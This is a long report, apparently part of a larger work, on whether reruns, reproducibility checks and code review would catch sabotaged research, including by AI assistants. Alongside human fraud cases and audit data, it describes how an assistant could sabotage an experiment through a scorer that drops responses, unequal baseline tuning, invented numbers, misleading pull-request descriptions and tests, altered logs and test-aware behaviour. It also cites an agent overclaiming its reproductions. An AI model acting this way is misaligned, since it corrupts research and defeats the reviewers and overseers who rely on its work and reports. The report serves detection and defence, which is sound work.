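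For 153 of the trials, Carlisle had the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He found false data in 67 of those (44%), but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%). The spreadsheets contained signs of false data that a summary table would hide, such as copied blocks of rows. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* cites the 44% as if it were the rate for all submitted trials, but it is about three times the overall rate Carlisle found.

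The gap overstates the effect of having the data, because the editors asked for the 153 trials' spreadsheets partly where they already had doubts. But even if false data were four times as common in those trials as in the other 373, the rate in the others would be 11%, or about 41 trials, and Carlisle would have found only 6 of them. *Anaesthesia* later widened its requests. For nine months from June 2023, its editors asked for patient data and statistical code for every trial they sent to peer reviewers (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*).

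Carlisle had earlier shown that summary tables can expose a fraud if the researcher has published enough of them. In a properly randomised trial, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and over many trials those differences should follow a predictable pattern. People who invent data tend to make the groups too similar. In 2012, Carlisle found that the trials of the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii were very unlikely to have come from real randomisation. An investigation led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*. Three German anaesthetists had remarked in a letter published in 2000 that Fujii's results were unnaturally neat, but he went on publishing for another decade.

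### Five exposed cases

The following cases differ in how long the problem lasted and what the people around it failed to check. MIT has not published its findings about the fourth case, and the two sides still dispute much of the fifth.

| Case | How long it lasted | Who noticed | What had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diederik Stapel, social psychology | At least seven years, to 2011 | Three junior colleagues | Co-authors accepted data they had not seen him collect |
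| Jan Hendrik Schön, physics | About four years, to 2002 | Other physicists | Nobody insisted on notebooks or raw data |
| Michael LaCour, political science | Five months after publication, to May 2015 | Researchers planning a follow-up | His co-author had not confirmed that the survey took place |
| MIT paper on AI and materials discovery | Six months after release, to May 2025 | A computer scientist from outside | Readers relied on the student's account of the data |
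| ByteDance intern | Ten days or four months in 2024, depending on the account | Engineers whose training runs failed | Nobody routinely checked shared files for changes |

Stapel, a professor at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, told collaborators that he had run experiments in schools and elsewhere, and gave them finished data files. Some of his doctoral students based their dissertations on data he had invented. Three junior researchers gathered evidence for months before they reported him. Committees from three universities then found fraud in 55 publications. The reported effects were very large, and the predictions almost always came true. Reviewers and editors had seen those results for years, and earlier suspicions among colleagues had not exposed the fraud.

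Schön reported striking electrical measurements at Bell Labs, including some on transistors made from single molecules. Other laboratories failed to repeat the work, but their failures were hard to interpret because Schön might have had better samples. In 2002, Lydia Sohn at Princeton and Paul McEuen at Cornell pointed out that graphs of supposedly different experiments contained identical random noise, which two real measurements would never share. Investigators found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations they examined. Schön could not defend himself with raw data because he had kept no proper notebooks and had deleted most of his files, which he said he did for lack of disk space.

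LaCour's study, published in *Science*, reported that a short conversation with a gay canvasser lastingly increased voters' support for same-sex marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla wanted to extend it, but far fewer people answered their pilot survey than LaCour had reported. They contacted the survey company he had supposedly used, whose staff knew nothing about the project. With Peter Aronow, they also found that the voters' starting opinions closely matched an existing national survey, and that the later answers looked like the first ones with simple random noise added. LaCour's co-author, Donald Green, asked the journal to retract the paper.

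In November 2024, the MIT economics student Aidan Toner-Rodgers released a paper that was never published in a journal. The paper, a study of 1,018 scientists at an unnamed company, reported that an AI tool had increased their discovery of new materials by 44%. Prominent economists praised it. The following January, a computer scientist who knew materials research asked two of them how the tool worked and how a lab he had never heard of could have achieved such gains. They could not resolve his questions and took them to MIT. In May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, but gave no details because of student privacy rules.

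Of the five cases, only ByteDance's involved interference with other people's work. The Chinese company, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company alleged that he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and said that its official projects were unaffected (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024).

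The trial court ordered the intern, Tian Keyu, to pay 500,000 yuan and give up his internship pay. It treated his conduct as a breach of contract rather than a crime, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*. ByteDance's appeal was still pending when 凤凰网科技 published *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* in October 2026.

That month, Tian said on a podcast that he had used a GPT model to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's training jobs. He said he had done this by hand about five times over about ten days because the other intern had been shutting down people's programs and no manager had stepped in. He accepted that he should pay the compensation.

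Former colleagues answered with a long document describing a much larger campaign. By their account, as summarised in 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), the trouble began in March 2024 with an image-generation project called LlamaGen. Its training kept stalling until its author downloaded a fresh copy of T5, the language model it used to process text. A later comparison showed that someone had altered the shared copy.

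A video-generation project called Goku began having similar trouble in April. Training errors suddenly jumped, runs stopped without explanation, and the same code worked only some of the time. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle searched for the cause until they made a breakthrough on July 30. According to the document, scripts had replaced shared software files and then restored their original dates and permissions, which made the failures look random.

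The former colleagues also accuse Tian of demonstrating an open-source model, PixArt, as if he had trained it. They say the demonstration secretly added the word "City" to every prompt so that nobody could match its pictures with PixArt's, which would explain why buildings kept appearing in them. 快科技 cautions that these claims all come from one side and that the evidence and the courts must settle them. 凤凰网科技 checked the document's signatories and found that two were joint first authors on Goku, so they were in a position to know about the failures, though this does not establish who caused each one.

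### Why peer review seldom finds it

Peer reviewers usually receive little besides the manuscript. They spend a few hours on it and assume that the authors are honest, and experiments show that they miss most planted errors. They could not have seen from a manuscript that LaCour's survey company had no record of his survey, or that Stapel had never visited the schools. When *Anaesthesia*'s editors obtained spreadsheets before publication, they found false data in many submissions. Reviewers' poor record therefore seems to be largely a result of how little they are given.

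Colleagues and competitors had other ways to spot problems. Stapel's junior colleagues could watch how he worked over months and notice when his explanations did not fit together. Broockman and Kalla had to get the method working themselves, so they had to deal with a low response rate that a reader might have ignored. An expert reader may also notice that an effect is implausibly large. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* describes a group of trials of cognitive therapy for back pain that drew suspicion because they reported far larger benefits than any others in the field.

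Sometimes nobody asks whether a study took place. *Cochrane*, an article about the organisation that compiles reviews of medical evidence, describes one of its reviews, which had concluded that high doses of the drug mannitol reduced deaths after head injury. The reviewers rewrote it after an investigation could not confirm that three of the included trials had taken place.

All of these cases share a bias, because a fraud can be studied only if someone exposes it. The gap between surveys and retractions suggests that most misconduct stays hidden. Around 4% of Dutch researchers admitted to fabricating data within three years, but in 2018, Jeffrey Brainard and Jia You of *Science* counted only about four retractions for every 10,000 papers, and many retractions follow honest errors. The difference is about a hundredfold, though the comparison is loose because one figure counts people and the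 other counts papers.

The exposed cases probably also make fraud look easier to spot than it is. Schön reused graphs and claimed results that dozens of laboratories wanted to reproduce. A researcher who fabricates data with realistic noise, showing a modest improvement in an unfashionable area, gives colleagues little reason to check the work.

### What changes when an AI assistant does the work

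In most fraud cases, the person who controlled the data was also the person hiding the fraud. A researcher whose assistant has sabotaged an experiment is in a better position, because they own the files and want to find the flaw. The ByteDance engineers had this advantage, but by their account they still needed about four months to find the cause, even though crashes and stalled runs had made it clear from the start that something was wrong. If a flaw lets training finish normally and changes the score by three points, researchers might never look for it.

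Execution logs could remove the obstacle that investigators faced with Schön, as long as the assistant cannot edit them. If the account of the restored file dates at ByteDance is right, a record that the suspect can change may mislead anyone who relies on it. The model's reasoning is also less trustworthy than the record of its commands, because training in the Google run removed mentions of a shortcut but not the shortcut itself.

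Labs can also rerun the assistant on the same task many times, which they could never do with a human suspect. If an assistant introduces a certain flaw in 3% of attempts, 100 independent runs have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once, though someone must still recognise it. The runs also need the same model version and the same surrounding files, because a model that behaves differently in tests than in real projects could produce 100 clean results.

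AI agents can produce so much work that some of the clues that exposed human fraud no longer apply. In 2001, Schön was an author on a paper about every eight days, a pace that looks suspicious in hindsight. Nobody would find it strange if a group of AI agents finished that much in an afternoon. Users expect fast, tidy output from them, so it doesn't help distinguish invented results from real ones.

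A colleague who notices when explanations don't fit may be the hardest safeguard to replace. If one agent plans the experiment, others run it and another writes the summary, no person may be close enough to the work to notice. A lab could assign someone to read a random sample of sessions. If 1% of sessions contained a flaw, a sample of 50 would include at least one flawed session about 40% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so about 95% of the time, but the reader would still have to spot the flaw.

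Checks may also deter misconduct. In the Dutch survey, researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct had about 40% lower odds of committing it. This is only a correlation, and honest people may have more faith in reviewers. Training that penalises an AI model for the flaws a check finds might teach it to stop introducing them, or to introduce only those that the check misses.

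## Would rerunning the code and data catch sabotage?

Rerunning an experiment can expose a results table that does not match what the code produces. It usually misses a flaw in the code or the design, because the rerun repeats the flaw. In an audit of 110 economics and political science articles, about 85% of the published results could be reproduced, yet 26 of the articles contained substantive coding errors.

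### Four levels of checking

At the lowest level, a checker confirms only that the authors have released their code and data. Next, the checker tests whether the code runs and whether its output matches the published numbers. At the highest level, the checker tests robustness, meaning whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses.

Many papers don't release all the materials a checker would use to rerun them. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to look for the materials behind papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Of the 687 papers it could fully verify, 33% came with code, data and weights (the trained model's internal numbers). Another 44% lacked the weights, so a checker would have to train the model again, and 13% had no code.

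Released code often doesn't run. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021) tried more than 9,000 scripts in the statistics language R that researchers had shared alongside their data. On the first attempt, 74% stopped with an error, and 56% still did after an automatic clean-up. The most common errors involved software libraries. João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues had earlier tested hundreds of thousands of notebooks (documents that combine code with its output) from the code-sharing site GitHub. About 24% ran without errors and only 4% gave the same results, although many of these notebooks were prototypes or teaching exercises.

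Whether a rerun reproduces the published numbers depends partly on which data it starts from. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. About 58% were fully reproducible from the final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. The difference came from the steps that turn raw data into the final dataset, such as excluding participants and constructing variables. If an assistant deleted inconvenient rows during those steps, rerunning only the analysis of the final dataset would not reveal it.

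The Social Science Reproduction Platform, where researchers record such attempts, uses a ten-level scale that takes this into account. Level 1 means that the data and code are missing, and level 10 means that the study is fully reproducible. By June 2024, fewer than 40% of the papers on the platform had reached level 10, according to *REPRO-Bench* (2025).

### How journals and conferences check

Some economics journals employ a data editor, whose staff run each paper's replication package (the code, data and instructions) before publication. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (2022) describes a lab that trains students to do this.

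These checkers see many faulty packages that readers never see. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) report in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* that only one in five packages submitted for the World Bank's own checks reproduces as submitted. At the American Economic Association, 31 of 404 conditionally accepted manuscripts needed no changes to their packages.

Journal rules seem to make studies easier to reproduce. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) presents an AI-assisted workflow that retrieves a study's materials, rebuilds its software environment, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. In a sample of 384 political science studies, the share that the workflow could fully reproduce rose from 29.6% before journals adopted a data-transparency policy called DA-RT to 79.8% afterwards. When it could retrieve the materials, the workflow reproduced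 237 of 251 studies (94%). Researchers' habits and software also changed over those years, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

Most research never receives a reproducibility check. Only one in 20 World Bank working papers later appeared in a journal that verifies reproducibility, according to *Introducing Reproducible Research Standards at the World Bank* (2024).

Many computer science conferences offer artifact evaluation, in which researchers can submit the code and data behind an accepted paper to a volunteer committee. The Association for Computing Machinery, which runs many of these conferences, awards separate badges for materials that are publicly available, for materials that work, and for results that another team has reproduced. A paper can earn the availability badge even if nobody has run its code.

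NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme in 2019, with a code-sharing policy, a checklist and a challenge in which volunteers try to reproduce papers. Authors state on the checklist whether they have, for example, described their training settings, reported error bars and released their code. The checklist can prompt an honest researcher to fix an omission. However, reviewers are not required to check the answers by running the code, so an assistant that wrote a misleading paper could also give misleading answers on the checklist.

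### The audit of 110 articles

The Institute for Replication, which organises reproductions of published social science, led the audit. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of researchers examined articles that 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. All the journals required authors to share data and code, and most had a data editor. Many teams began work at one-day events called replication games, and they spent an average of 13 working days on each article.

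Teams fixed missing software packages and broken file paths, and the audit did not count these as failures. In the 15% of cases that failed, some of the code or data was missing, the code did not run, or its results were inconsistent with the article.

The coding errors included large numbers of duplicated observations and a model with missing terms. In some studies, the code mislabelled the treatment status of many or all observations. In others, the code used a different model from the one described in the article. If the 85% reproducibility rate applies to all 110 articles, about 16 failed the check. Even if all of those had coding errors, about ten of the 26 flawed articles would still have passed.

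Not all of these errors affected a study's conclusions. The article gives no total for those that did, but it describes several as major. The teams probably also missed some errors, because many packages lacked the raw data or the code that cleaned it.

The teams also tested robustness by changing choices such as which observations to include or how to measure the outcome. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and in the same direction. The rate was 78% when teams changed how they measured the main explanatory variable, but 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. In three studies, none of the originally significant estimates stayed significant.

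Teams with more coding experience found fewer robust results. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues think experienced researchers may be better at spotting weak results, so a novice's report of no problems is less reassuring.

AI models have made much larger audits possible. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to check 4,452 packages from five economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices. This 78% is not comparable to the smaller audit's 15% failure rate, because one discrepancy in an appendix is enough to count. The workflow also tested how much results depended on single units of data, such as one observation. Removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles.

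### Why a rerun repeats the flaw

A program that drops 50 responses will drop them again when rerun. In the example from the first section, both methods should score 80%, but every rerun of the faulty scorer gives the new method the same misleading 84.2%.

Rerunning the biased design repeats the twenty tuning runs for the new method and the single run for the baseline, and again produces scores of 80% and 76%. If the package contains only the final settings, as many do, the checker wouldn't repeat the tuning.

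Rerunning the code does catch an invented number, because the code cannot produce it. If the paper reports 84% and the program outputs 80%, the checker sees the contradiction immediately.

Picking the best of twenty runs is harder to catch. A program makes its random choices from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed leads to the same choices. If the authors supply the seed of their luckiest run, a rerun will produce the same score.

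| Flaw in the example | Published scores, new method against baseline | Rerun with the original seeds | Does the rerun expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report: invented number | 84% against 80% | 80% against 80% | Yes |
| False report: best of twenty runs | 83.7% against 80% | 83.7% against 80% | Only with new seeds |
| Code mismatch: dropped responses | 84.2% against 80% | 84.2% against 80% | No |
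| Biased design: unequal tuning | 80% against 76% | 80% against 76% | No |

A robustness check could expose the biased design. If the checker gives the baseline twenty tuning runs too, the baseline's accuracy rises to 80% and the improvement disappears. However, someone has to think of changing the tuning, and the extra runs take more compute than a simple rerun.

Invented data can also pass a rerun. Anyone who ran Michael LaCour's analysis on his fabricated survey would have got his published results. A rerun rules out an invented results table only if the checker knows where the data came from and confirms that the program calculates the score rather than printing a number someone typed into it.

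AI-written code may contain more of the flaws that a rerun misses. Singh and colleagues cite a test of AI agents on econometric tasks. In that test, letting the agents run and revise their code raised the share of correct results from 79% to 97%, and in every remaining failure the code ran normally but gave wrong numbers. An agent can easily fix an error that stops the program, but it may not notice one that produces a plausible result.

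### Noise between runs

A rerun may not match the paper even when the work has no flaw. Suppose a paper reports the average accuracy over five seeds, and a checker repeats the experiment with five new ones. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1²/5 + 1²/5), or about 0.63 points.

Two honestly reported averages will therefore differ by less than about 1.2 points 95% of the time (1.96 × 0.63). In practice, the checker has to estimate the standard deviation from the same ten runs, which raises the threshold for statistical significance to almost 1.5 points. A false report that added one point to the average would go undetected about two times in three, even if the checker knew the exact standard deviation.

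For an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, the authors and the checker would each need about 17 seeds. For a half-point difference, each would need about 64. With a large model, every extra seed can require another expensive training run.

The same calculation applies when researchers compare a new method with a baseline. If a flaw cancels a real one-point improvement, they have little reason to suspect sabotage, because a sound experiment with five seeds often misses an improvement that small.

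Running more seeds makes the average more precise but does not remove an error that affects every run. If the scorer always drops 50 of the new method's responses, the average accuracy over a hundred seeds will still be wrong.

Noise also makes large reproduction projects hard to interpret. Salunkhe and colleagues had AI agents attempt 400 reproductions of machine-learning results. In 76 of them, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a score too far from the published one to count as a match. The researchers could not separate the agents' mistakes from variation between random seeds and hardware, because no human had reproduced the papers on the same machines.

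### Seeds, software versions and records

Reusing the original random seeds removes most of the noise. If the same code, data and seed always give exactly the same score, even a difference of 0.1 points needs an explanation. But graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences can grow during training. Labs can choose slower settings that keep the order fixed, although a different model of processor may still give a different score.

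Rerunning with new seeds then shows whether the published score was typical. In the best-of-twenty example, where the standard deviation was two points, five new runs would usually average between about 78% and 82%. That would show that the method doesn't normally score 83.7%, but it wouldn't prove that the authors had picked their best run, since a single run could have scored that high by luck.

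Researchers can also pin the software environment by recording the exact version of every library. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (2026), for example, lists the R, Stata and Python libraries its code needs. A different version can change the results substantially. In one study from the 110-article audit, about half the main claims no longer held when a team used a newer version of R, because R's default way of generating random numbers had changed.

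Pinning can preserve sabotage too. In the ByteDance case, a checker who copied the whole environment would also have copied the altered language model that former engineers described. It is safer to copy the list of versions and download each item again from its official source.

Provenance records show which code version, data file, command and seed produced each published number. They can help detect selective reporting, for example by showing that the authors launched twenty runs and reported one. A lab can also store a digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if anyone edits the file. The records must be kept where the assistant cannot alter them.

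When an assistant does the research, the record may need to cover more than the final program. At an event described on the World Bank's data blog, Aubrey Jolex suggested that prompts, generated code and validation checks may need to be included. An investigator could then see when the scorer began dropping responses and whether anyone asked for the change.

### Using AI agents to rerun papers

Each agent in the *RECLAIM* test had to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers. The researchers chose the result and the acceptable margin of error beforehand. For 34 of the papers, they had confirmed that the code, data and weights were available. The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of those (41%). Its success rate was much lower when it had to write the experiment from scratch.

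The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so it doesn't show what the strongest models can do. Recent models score close to the maximum on an older test, CORE-Bench, but that test includes only papers whose code is known to reproduce.

An agent like DeepSeek-V4-Flash failing to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against the paper. A lab that treated every failure as possible sabotage would investigate more than half of the papers, and the agent itself would have caused many of the failures. Some agents measured the wrong released model, and others could not install the software. A lab checking its own assistant's work should have fewer of these problems because it has the original machines and files.

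An agent's claim of success also needs checking. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successful reproductions, but a separate AI model that examined the evidence from each run confirmed only 10. In nine of the 400 attempts, the agent failed mainly because it repeated a number from the authors' files instead of producing its own.

### What a cheap check is worth

Rerunning the code and data is cheap enough to be worth doing, even though it misses both code mismatches and biased designs. The agents in the *RECLAIM* test cost an average of $12.21 per attempt, or $66 per confirmed reproduction, including computing time. Many labs could afford to rerun every important result, at least where this does not require training a large model again.

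Deeper checks also depend on rerunning the code and data. Before reviewers read a program, they need to know that it produced the published results. Otherwise, an assistant could give them a clean version and use a different one for the experiment. Someone who rewrites the experiment also needs a reliable original score, or they may spend days looking for a bug to explain a fabricated number.

A saboteur that expects a rerun has good reason not to invent a score. It could still tamper with the scorer or tune the baseline badly, but for the misleading result to reproduce, the flaw has to be in the code, the data or the written method, where someone else can look for it.

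## Would human code review catch sabotage?

Human review can catch flaws that a rerun would only repeat, such as a scorer that drops some responses. But reviewers miss many ordinary errors, and at some companies they now read a smaller share of the code than they did before AI assistants wrote most of it. Researchers have hardly tested whether people would notice a deliberate flaw in research code.

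### What a reviewer does

At a typical software firm, a programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request containing the change and a short description. The reviewer sees the removed and added lines, usually with a few unchanged lines around them and the results of automated tests. The reviewer can ask questions, request corrections or approve the change, which the programmer then merges into the shared code.

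Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* and found that understanding the change is the hardest part of code review. Of the 873 programmers they surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. Reviewers who knew the files gave more detailed comments and were more likely to find subtle defects. Some reviewers who didn't know the files admitted that they looked mainly for obvious bugs.

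Many research groups have no code review process. A doctoral student may write an analysis script, run it and publish the results without anyone else opening the file. A machine-learning lab may review every change to its shared training code but still score an experiment with an unreviewed script written by one person or that person's AI assistant.

A second reader can find errors in a published analysis, as a well-known case from economics shows. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank slightly, on average, when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Three years later, the doctoral student Thomas Herndon obtained their spreadsheet and saw that a formula averaged only 15 of the 20 countries. He and two colleagues also objected to the study's exclusion of some available data and its weighting of countries. When they changed all three, average growth in the high-debt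 group rose from −0.1% to 2.2%.

The faulty formula accounted for only about 0.3 points of that difference. Most of it came from choices about data and weighting, which a reader checking only for programming mistakes would have accepted.

Some research organisations are now writing down what a reviewer should look for. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, that World Bank staff released more than 60 checks for an AI agent to run on research code. They were responding to the audit that found coding errors in 26 of 110 articles.

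### How many defects reviewers find

Michael Fagan of IBM turned code review into a formal procedure in 1976. A small team met to read a program line by line and recorded the errors it found. In one of his examples, a program at the insurer Aetna, these inspections found 82% of the errors discovered during development. The true share was probably lower, because that figure leaves out errors nobody discovered.

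Fagan's method was slow, and most companies now use lighter reviews in which each person reads the changes on their own screen. Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 comments from such reviews at Microsoft. Only 78 of them (14%) were about defects, although 44% of the programmers they surveyed said they did reviews mainly to find defects. Another 29% of the comments suggested improvements such as clearer or shorter code. Of the 78 defect comments, 65 concerned logic, mostly simple mistakes such as an overlooked special case, and only six raised higher-level problems.

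These figures do not give a recall rate either, because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) has the same problem. It compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Google's Chromium OS with 239 defects that escaped review. The researchers collected the two groups differently, so 516 out of 755 (68%) is not the share of defects that reviewers caught.

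In a 2009 study of records from a programming course, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk found that code reviews worked best at a reading speed of 200 lines an hour or less. The programmers were reviewing their own work, so someone reading another person's code might need to go even more slowly.

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes earlier research by Adam Porter and colleagues, in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found.

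General checklists have a weaker record. In 1995, Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili had 48 graduate students search software specifications for faults. Students with a general checklist did no better than students with no set method. Students who were each given a specific kind of fault to look for, and a procedure for finding it, detected about 35% more faults. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarises an experiment with 183 students and 915 reviews, in which making some of the reviews more fun with a tool that had game-like features did not help.

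### Planted errors in journal papers

Medical journals have run the best-known trials of whether scientific readers notice serious errors. In 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*. *The Peer Review Process* notes that no reviewer found more than five. The same year, William Baxt and colleagues sent an invented paper with ten major errors to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. About two thirds of them did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

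*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers each received three papers. Some reviewers had training between papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package.

| Trial | Major errors in each paper | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues, 221 reviewers | 8 | 2 |
| Baxt and colleagues, 203 reviewers | 10 | About a third |
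| Schroter and colleagues, 607 reviewers | 9 | 2.6 to 3.0, depending on the paper |

Training peer reviewers helped only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* cites a comparison in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. It also reports that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the published papers were.

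If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one of three independent reviewers notices it is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The real chance is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to notice. Reviewers in the Schroter trial found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a study assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error in all three papers. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

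These trials may understate what a code reviewer can do. Journal reviewers had only the manuscript, while a code reviewer can run the program, inspect its output and question the author. Some journal reviewers may also have stopped listing errors once they had enough reasons to reject the paper. But a saboteur would probably plant only one flaw, so a reviewer could not rely on finding another problem first.

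Most of the planted errors were also problems with how a medical study was designed, analysed or reported, so they resemble the running example's unequal tuning more than its dropped responses. The results give a rough idea of how often expert readers overlook a weak experiment, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch faulty code.

### When the amount of code doubles

Reviewers have more to read now that AI writes so much code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The average developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

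If reviewers read 200 lines an hour, a developer who submits 21 changes of 35 lines in a month creates nearly four hours of reading for colleagues, and one who submits 44 changes of 61 lines creates about 13.5 hours. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a few very long changes can add a lot to the total.

The company did not add that much review time. Its total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

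| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Because the total had grown so much, the number of changes without human comments roughly quadrupled.

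Even so, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the 14 days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project. The researchers call this result only suggestive, because they could not tell whether a fix touched the same files.

Quality may have held up, perhaps because the AI-written code was good or because the automated reviewers caught the worst problems, or more errors may have gone unseen. He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new.

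The steady reversal rate is even less reassuring for research code. People reverse a change after they notice a problem, and customers soon complain if a product stops working, but nobody does when a scorer gives a new method four extra points.

### How people review AI-written code

Developers say they are warier of AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. When some uncertainty remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, they also put less weight on passing tests and more on working through critical cases themselves.

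Records of actual reviews are less encouraging. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. About 61% received no review, and AI agents alone reviewed most of the others. By their counts, humans helped review only about 16%.

In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test. Many of the other comments may also have been brief, because the researchers counted remarks like "thanks" as human review.

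*On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without an explicit review. Projects approved them faster when the contributor did not own the code, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work. When people do review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

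An experiment summarised by Rahman and colleagues suggests that labelling code as AI-written may not help reviewers much. The experimenters asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, and varied its complexity and whether the label said a human or an AI wrote it. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

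Some staff at AI companies have largely stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. The paper's analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

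### Reviewing without assuming good faith

Reviewers normally assume the author wants the code to work. They use the description to understand the change, and they look more closely at anything that seems odd. An assistant trying to mislead them could write the description, comments and tests as well as the flaw.

In the running example, the description might read "Handle responses with no extractable answer", and the accompanying test might confirm that the scorer no longer crashes on such a response. The reviewer would see an accurate description and a passing test, but the scorer would still leave 50 wrong answers out of the accuracy calculation.

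A saboteur can gain trust by first doing good work, as happened with XZ Utils, a compression program used on many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and added a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. The Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered it in 2024 while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, not while reviewing the code. The project had very few reviewers, so the case is weak evidence about whether a well-staffed team would catch sabotage.

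Reviewers do better when they know what to look for. In a 2022 experiment by Larissa Braz and colleagues, 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, reviewed code containing a security vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even one tailored to the vulnerability.

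A lab could ask reviewers to check whether a change could favour one method over another. This would probably work better than telling them to be suspicious of everything, which could produce many false alarms. No one appears to have tested either instruction on sabotaged research code.

### Finding the flaws in the running example

The dropped responses are a mismatch between the code and the method section, which defines accuracy over all 1,000 questions. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines has little reason to object, because skipping a response that the program cannot read is often sensible. The problem becomes clear when the reviewer compares the code with the method section. They could also have the program print how many responses it scored for each method, which would give 950 for one and 1,000 for the other.

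A reviewer needs to know the field to spot the biased design, because comparing the code with the paper does not expose it. Someone who has worked with the baseline may remember that it usually scores around 80% and wonder why it reached only 76%. Others may notice the unequal tuning, but only if they see both sets of runs. If the assistant tuned the baseline in March and the new method in May, no single pull request would show the difference.

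Code review cannot reveal a false report when the code is sound but someone changed the reported number after the code ran. The reviewer would need to check the execution log or rerun the code.

### Rules for reviewing research code

Keeping changes small is the easiest rule to justify. The evidence on complexity and reading speed supports it only indirectly, because none of it comes from tests of splitting one large change into several. Splitting can also hide a flaw that depends on two distant parts of the program, since each part may look harmless on its own. Someone should therefore read the whole finished experiment before the lab relies on its result.

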